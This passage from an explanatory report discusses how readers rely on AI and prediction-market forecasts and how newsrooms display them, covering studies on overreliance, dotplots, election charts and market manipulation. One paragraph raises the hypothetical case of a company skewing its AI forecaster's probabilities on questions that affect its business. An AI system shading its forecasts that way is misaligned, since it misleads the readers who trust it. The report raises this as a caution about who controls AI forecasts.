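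The ranking of the assistants also depended on the Bitcoin question. Without it, the superforecaster assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers didn't find consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more, or that using the same assistant made people's answers so similar that the crowd's average became less accurate.

There is little newer evidence. *Programming Prescience* (2026) still describes forecasting with AI as an understudied part of research on how people and AI systems work together. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people in Berkeley worked with one of four models on Polymarket questions that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. The person's abilities predicted the team's accuracy, but the model's scores on standard tests did not. The main analysis covered only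 77 people. Only Gemini 3 Pro was recent, and the other three models were already well behind the best available. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with the strongest models of 2026.

### When the source is better than the reader

Overreliance means following a source more than its accuracy justifies. If the source is much better than the reader, it takes a lot of reliance to reach that point. Suppose that a reader's estimates typically miss an event's real chance by 20 points and an AI's by 10, and that their errors are unrelated. If the reader closes a share *w* of the gap between their own belief and the forecast, the average penalty is

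$$(1-w)^2 \times 0.20^2 + w^2 \times 0.10^2$$

| Share of the gap closed | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.040 |
| A third, as in the recession experiment | 0.019 |
| 80%, the best possible | 0.008 |
| All of it | 0.010 |

Copying the AI's probability is overreliance here, because the reader ignores some of their own knowledge. But it scores only 0.002 worse than the best possible response, while the usual habit of moving a third of the way toward the AI's probability scores 0.011 worse.

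Even the 80% depends on the reader having information the AI lacks. Readers often get their beliefs from the same polls and news reports the AI has read, so they tend to make some of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the reader's most accurate option is to copy the AI outright. Readers with first-hand information have more reason to keep their own view.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives figures that suggest how much more accurate the best AI systems may be than ordinary people. The AI systems score 68.8 on ForecastBench's accuracy index and ordinary people score 62.8, where perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.10 and 0.14. The comparison is rough because the people and the systems answered different questions.

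The calculation changes if the AI's typical error is larger on some questions than on others. Lee and See call trust specific when it attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than the whole machine. A record that justifies near-total deference on whether an event will happen by a certain date doesn't justify it on conditional or causal questions, or on the progress of AI itself. Readers can't make these distinctions if a page shows only "AI forecast: 68%".

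Harford objects to deferring even to an accurate machine, because he argues that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires. Officials who ask a machine for scenarios miss the discussion that would have prepared them, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses what they would have learned from drafting it. He cites work by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

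This argument applies well to planners and to anyone willing to enter a tournament. It applies less to ordinary readers, who were never going to research the chance of a recession, so reading someone else's number doesn't replace any thinking of their own. It still weakens the hope that published odds will cool political arguments, since the people in those tournaments made forecasts themselves. It is also another reason to ask readers for their own estimate first.

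Harford also worries about who controls the forecasts, because some of the world's most powerful companies own the systems, and predictions can be attempts to shape the future. If a company shifted its system's probabilities by five percentage points only on questions that affected its business, readers who had learned to defer to the system would adopt the bias. If the events were close to toss-ups, it would take about 400 settled questions of that kind for the error to reach two standard errors.

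## How should a forecast be displayed if readers are to understand it?

Most forecasts in the news appear as a bare percentage. Few newsrooms draw the forecast as a dial, a bar or a set of dots, or explain where it came from. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) examined about 900 articles from 17 German- and English-language outlets and found only 75 graphics that showed uncertainty explicitly.

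They also held a one-day workshop with 11 data journalists from German and Swiss newsrooms. The journalists said they often decided by intuition whether to show uncertainty, and judged the result from clicks and reader comments. One team had not highlighted the overlapping ranges in a poll chart because it wanted to show clearly that one party was ahead. The journalists favoured ranges and short explanations, but they knew of no accepted standard, even for election polls.

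### Six ways to show one forecast

Suppose a model forecasts that Senator Ruiz, an invented candidate, will get 51% of the vote, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The formula for turning vote shares into chances gives her about a 68% chance of winning. The table describes six ways to show this forecast.

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "68%" |
| Frequency | "Ruiz wins in about 7 out of 10 simulated elections" |
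| Gauge | A dial running from "loses" to "wins", with the needle about a third of the way from the middle to "wins" |
| Interval | A bar from 47% to 55% of the vote, with a mark at 51% and a line at 50% |
| Quantile dotplot | Twenty dots piled into a small hill above a scale of vote shares, about 14 to the right of the 50% line and 6 to the left |
| Animated outcomes | One simulated result after another, such as 53%, then 49%, then 51%, with Ruiz losing in about a third of them |

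To make the dotplot, a computer sorts the model's simulated results from lowest to highest and picks 20 at equal steps along the list. Each dot stands for a 5% chance, so the reader can estimate Ruiz's chance of winning by counting the dots that show a win. Statistical Modeling's *Subtleties of discretized density plots* explains that people are bad at judging the area under a curve, and counting dots replaces that task. *MetaExplorer* (2023) notes that intervals are also widely misread, and cites several experiments in which people drew better conclusions from dots.

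A gauge is easy to read at a glance but shows less information. In one experiment on AI predictions, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), the needle display could show a spread of probabilities only as a uniform range, so viewers could not tell that values in the middle were more likely than those at the ends.

The last three forms need more information than a market price provides. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, points out that the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event is a single probability, while the uncertainty of a quantity such as a vote share is a distribution. An election model supplies both, but a 68-cent contract supplies only the probability. A newsroom could show it by colouring 68 dots out of 100, but the dots' positions would carry no information.

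A frequency also needs a reference class. From "7 times in 10", readers can't tell whether the ten are elections, polls or experts. "In 7 out of 10 simulated elections" makes this clear, but it would be false for a market price, which doesn't come from simulations.

### Catching a bus with dots

*When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced quantile dotplots to show predicted bus arrival times on a phone screen. The variance of people's probability estimates was about 13% lower with the dots than with a smooth curve.

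*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether dots also led to better decisions. In the study, 408 people each decided about 40 times when to leave for a bus. In one scenario, a person watched television at home before meeting friends for brunch. Each minute at home earned 8 coins, each minute at brunch earned 14, and each minute at the bus stop cost 14. After each choice, the computer drew an arrival time at random from the forecast and showed the person the result. The coins were converted into a cash bonus.

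Some people saw only the most likely arrival time. Others saw one of several charts, or text giving the chance that the bus would come at a certain minute or later. The researchers compared the average payoff of each choice with the best payoff available.

| Display | Decisions by the last trial |
|---|---|
| 50 dots | 97% of the best possible payoff, the most consistent of all |
| 20 dots, or a curve of the chance of still catching the bus | Around 95% |
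| Text with a 60% or 99% chance | Nearly as good as 20 dots |
| Text with an 85% chance | Close to showing no uncertainty |
| Most likely arrival time only | About 5 points below the 50 dots |

With the five-point gain, payoffs fell about 3% short of the best possible, down from about 8%. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2 to 8 points. The dots also helped prevent very bad decisions. The researchers' model predicted that more than 95% of decisions with 50 dots would earn at least 80% of the best payoff.

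Showing an 85% chance helped less than showing 60% or 99%, which seems odd. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single probability suits some decisions and not others, while a chart lets people look up the probability they need. They don't expect 60% or 99% to be better in every situation. Participants may also have taken 85% and 99% to mean much the same thing.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) re-examined the experiment and noted that a perfectly rational person could have made the best choice from any of the displays, apparently even from the arrival time alone. If so, the dots helped by making the information easier to use.

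These results support using dots to show a model's forecast of a vote share, a temperature or an inflation rate. They are weaker evidence for showing a market's 68% forecast as dots, because a yes-or-no forecast has no other probabilities for the reader to look up. The participants were also experienced online workers who saw the outcome after every choice. Their decisions improved by about 5 points over the session when they used the best displays, and newspaper readers rarely get that much practice.

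Readers also need quantile dotplots explained to them. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people unfamiliar with the dotplots thought they looked vaguer than a smooth curve. In a second pilot, people ranked them as more concrete after an explanation. The best display may also depend on its purpose. The 2020 review cites a study in which the charts that best helped people understand the size of an effect were not the ones that best helped them make decisions.

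### Election charts in the 2022 midterms

*Swaying the Public?*, Yang and colleagues' study of the governors' races, also compared displays. The website showed each visitor one of four charts, chosen at random. On 27 October 2022, all four showed Brian Kemp, the Republican governor of Georgia, with a 73% chance of beating Stacey Abrams.

1. One hill of 100 dots, with the outcomes in which Abrams won on the left and those in which Kemp won on the right.
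2. Two hills of dots on the same scale, one for each candidate's vote share.
3. Two shaded bars, one for each candidate, covering 95% of the simulated vote shares. Abrams's ran from 43% to 53.7% and Kemp's from 46.3% to 57%.
4. An animation lasting about a minute, in which balls bounced down through a board of pegs and piled up into a hill. A taller board meant a less certain race.

In earlier interviews, 12 of 13 people had mistaken marks such as dots for real things like votes, districts or polls. The website's captions therefore explained that each dot was one possible outcome and added a frequency: "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73".

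Participants rated their emotions, trust and intentions on seven-point scales. When the forecast favoured a Democrat, positive emotions rose by 0.35 points and negative ones fell by 0.30 compared with an earlier survey. Trust rose by 0.50 when the forecast favoured a Democrat and by 0.82 when it favoured a Republican. The changes in trust are hard to interpret because the earlier survey asked about election forecasts generally and the later one asked about the forecast on the screen.

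The comparison between charts is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. The shaded bars generally had the strongest effects. When the forecast favoured a Republican, people who saw the bars rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single hill, probably because two overlapping bars look like a close race. Of 258 comments from people who saw the bars, 76 mentioned that a vote could be decisive, compared with 30 of 264 for the single hill.

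That is a large difference between two accurate displays of the same forecast. But it is a difference in what people said they would do, and 77% of those who finished the study reported voting, while turnout in the 2022 midterms was about 46%.

A chart that is easy to understand can still divide people by party. The single hill produced large gaps between Republicans and Democrats in emotions and trust. The two hills, which confused people most, seemed to reduce those gaps. Yang and colleagues suspect that people connect a clear chart more strongly to what they already believe. Of 278 comments, 32 described the animation as unscientific, random or irrelevant to elections.

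The study did not measure whether any chart made people's beliefs more accurate. It also had no text-only group, partly because the researchers thought text would give people less information, so it can't show whether a chart works better than the sentence "Kemp has a 73% chance of winning". The researchers deliberately recommended none of the four charts. When they later let people choose a display for simulated elections, plain text was the most popular.

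A better test would ask people for their own probabilities during a real election. *Projecting the Public* (2026) describes a live dashboard that hundreds of people watched on election night in 2024, and reports measures of trust and understanding. The dashboard displayed vote counts instead of forecasts, but the study shows that researchers can run such a test while votes are coming in.

### When the number's meaning is unclear

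A better chart can't help readers who don't know what its numbers measure. For *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty*, Sah, Markant and colleagues (2026) collected 360 posts containing charts from a Reddit forum about Kalshi. The most common topic in the 66 excerpts they annotated was what the values on a chart meant.

One user complained that a screen showed 42%, the price of the last trade, beside a cash value based on what a seller would get now. Others discussed why the percentages for several outcomes didn't add up to 100. Another dismissed a 99% price because hardly anyone had traded. People who post on a forum when confused are not typical users, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But many of them presumably trade on Kalshi, and television viewers have even less reason to know how a last price differs from a forecast.

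### What to print with the number

Showing the exact question matters most when the contract's wording is narrower than the headline. Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israeli soil on 10 March 2026. The rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for the *Times of Israel*, wrote that a missile had hit open ground, and bettors who stood to lose money threatened to kill him unless he changed the story. More than 90% of the $14 million in trading came after the event, when the price reflected what traders thought the rules and Fabian's wording implied rather than the chance of an attack.

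Readers also need to know who supplied the number and who paid. Richard Tofel, who has written ethics codes for newsrooms, argues in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets* that a newsroom whose parent company has a deal with a prediction market should always tell its audience how it benefits. He would also bar top editors and executives from these markets and stop reporters from betting on subjects they cover. CNN apparently bars all its employees from the markets, and ProPublica bars its staff from betting on news events. The Media and Democracy Project goes further in The Intercept (2026), urging outlets to adopt and publish policies that limit their use of market prices and their deals with prediction market companies.

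Readers could use a record of past calibration to judge how far to trust the source. Yang and colleagues suggest explaining after an election how the result relates to the forecast, but they did not test a calibration record. A base rate gives readers a starting point, especially for dramatic events that rarely happen. But traders probably know the base rate already, so a reader who averages it with the market price counts the same information twice.

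Trading volume is harder to explain. Whirligig Bear's *Don't just put the chart on the screen* (2026) criticises a *Wall Street Journal* article for showing Polymarket's prices for American airstrikes without any trading figures. The contract on a strike against Colombia by the end of 2026 had attracted $135,696 in total trading. By comparison, about $80,000 of shares were traded each day in a struggling chocolate retailer with a market value of $18 million. Whirligig Bear thinks a few thousand dollars could have moved the Colombia price temporarily. The criticism goes against the author's commercial interest in promoting these markets, since their website may earn fees for referring customers to Kalshi.

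Trading volume can make a market's forecast look more or less reliable than it is. Whirligig Bear cites an estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume may be wash trading, in which traders deal with themselves to make a market look busy. In the 2024 election, high-volume markets were no more accurate than low-volume ones of the same type. The amount of money needed to move the price is therefore more useful to readers than the total traded. Whirligig Bear suggests measuring the money on offer within five cents of the current price, every hour for a day.

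### Hall's rules for broadcasters

Hall wants broadcasters to avoid thin markets, compare prices with polls, and look for signs of manipulation when the two diverge sharply. In Free Systems, he addresses his proposal for average prices to the exchanges, which supply the numbers that television shows.

Averaging the market price over time would reduce the effect of a brief manipulation. If a large order raises a price from 68 to 76 cents for one hour, a 24-hour average, weighted by time, rises by only a third of a cent. But averaging also delays the effect of real news. If a scandal permanently cuts the price from 68 to 40 cents, the average will still be 61 cents six hours later. A 24-hour average would suit a newspaper in August but be useless on election night.

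Hall would also accept volume-weighted averages, which protect less well against a manipulator who trades heavily. If a quarter of the day's trading happened during that one-hour spike, the average would rise by two cents.

These proposals are sensible, but most of them are based on argument rather than tests. Researchers have tested the wording of forecasts much more than the context around them.

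| Element | Tested on readers? |
|---|---|
| Chance that the event won't happen | Yes, students misread rain forecasts less often |
| Vote share beside the win probability | Yes, French voters named the right finalists more often |
| Number in the text instead of only a word | Yes, people's interpretations came closer to the intended meaning |
| Dots for a quantity | Yes for bus decisions; for elections, only effects on emotion, trust and intentions |
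| Question, deadline and contract rules | Advised by Whirligig Bear |
| Payment from the source | Advised by Tofel |
| Past calibration | Suggested by Yang and colleagues |
| Base rate | No test or newsroom rule among the proposals above |
| Minimum trading, average prices | Advised by Hall |

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper plans to print the headline "Traders give Ruiz 68% chance" five days before the election. The figures below are invented, apart from the track record, which applies Le's estimate for political contracts on Kalshi. The headline could become "Ruiz is the favourite but could well lose", with this box underneath:

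A forecast for a Senate election could read: "Will Ruiz win the Senate election on 7 November? Yes 68%, no 32%. The 68% is her chance of winning, not her share of the vote. Polls put her share at 51%, and they could easily be wrong by 2 points. The forecast is the average price over the past 24 hours on a prediction market, which pays this newspaper to show its prices. Candidates at this price have won 7 or 8 times in 10. In the week before the result, political contracts at this price have paid out about 80% of the time. Ruiz's party has won 5 of the last 8 elections for this seat. Moving the price by 5 cents would cost about $40,000."

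The first line gives the event and the date, so that readers don't mistake a contract on winning the seat for one on controlling the Senate. The second line gives the 32% chance of defeat alongside the 68% chance of winning, to remind readers that defeat is possible. At face value, 68% means about 7 wins in 10, but the track record of past prices suggests 8. The box gives both figures because that pattern may not hold this time.

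The third line deals with the most common confusion about election forecasts. The 2-point error also explains how a candidate who leads by 2 points can have a good chance of losing. Readers learn from the fourth line that the number comes from traders and that the newspaper has a financial reason to print it.

The last three lines help readers decide how much to trust the price. An editor short of space should cut the history first, since traders already know it, and then the trading figure if the market is busy. The date and the payment should stay where everyone can see them. Journalists in the workshop liked putting details behind links, which would shorten the box, but when researchers did this with the meanings of probability words, fewer than half of the readers looked.

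A television ticker has room for only the first two lines and the source. CNN's Greenland item could read "US takes control of any part of Greenland before January 2029: yes 36%, no 64%. Prices from Kalshi, a CNN partner."
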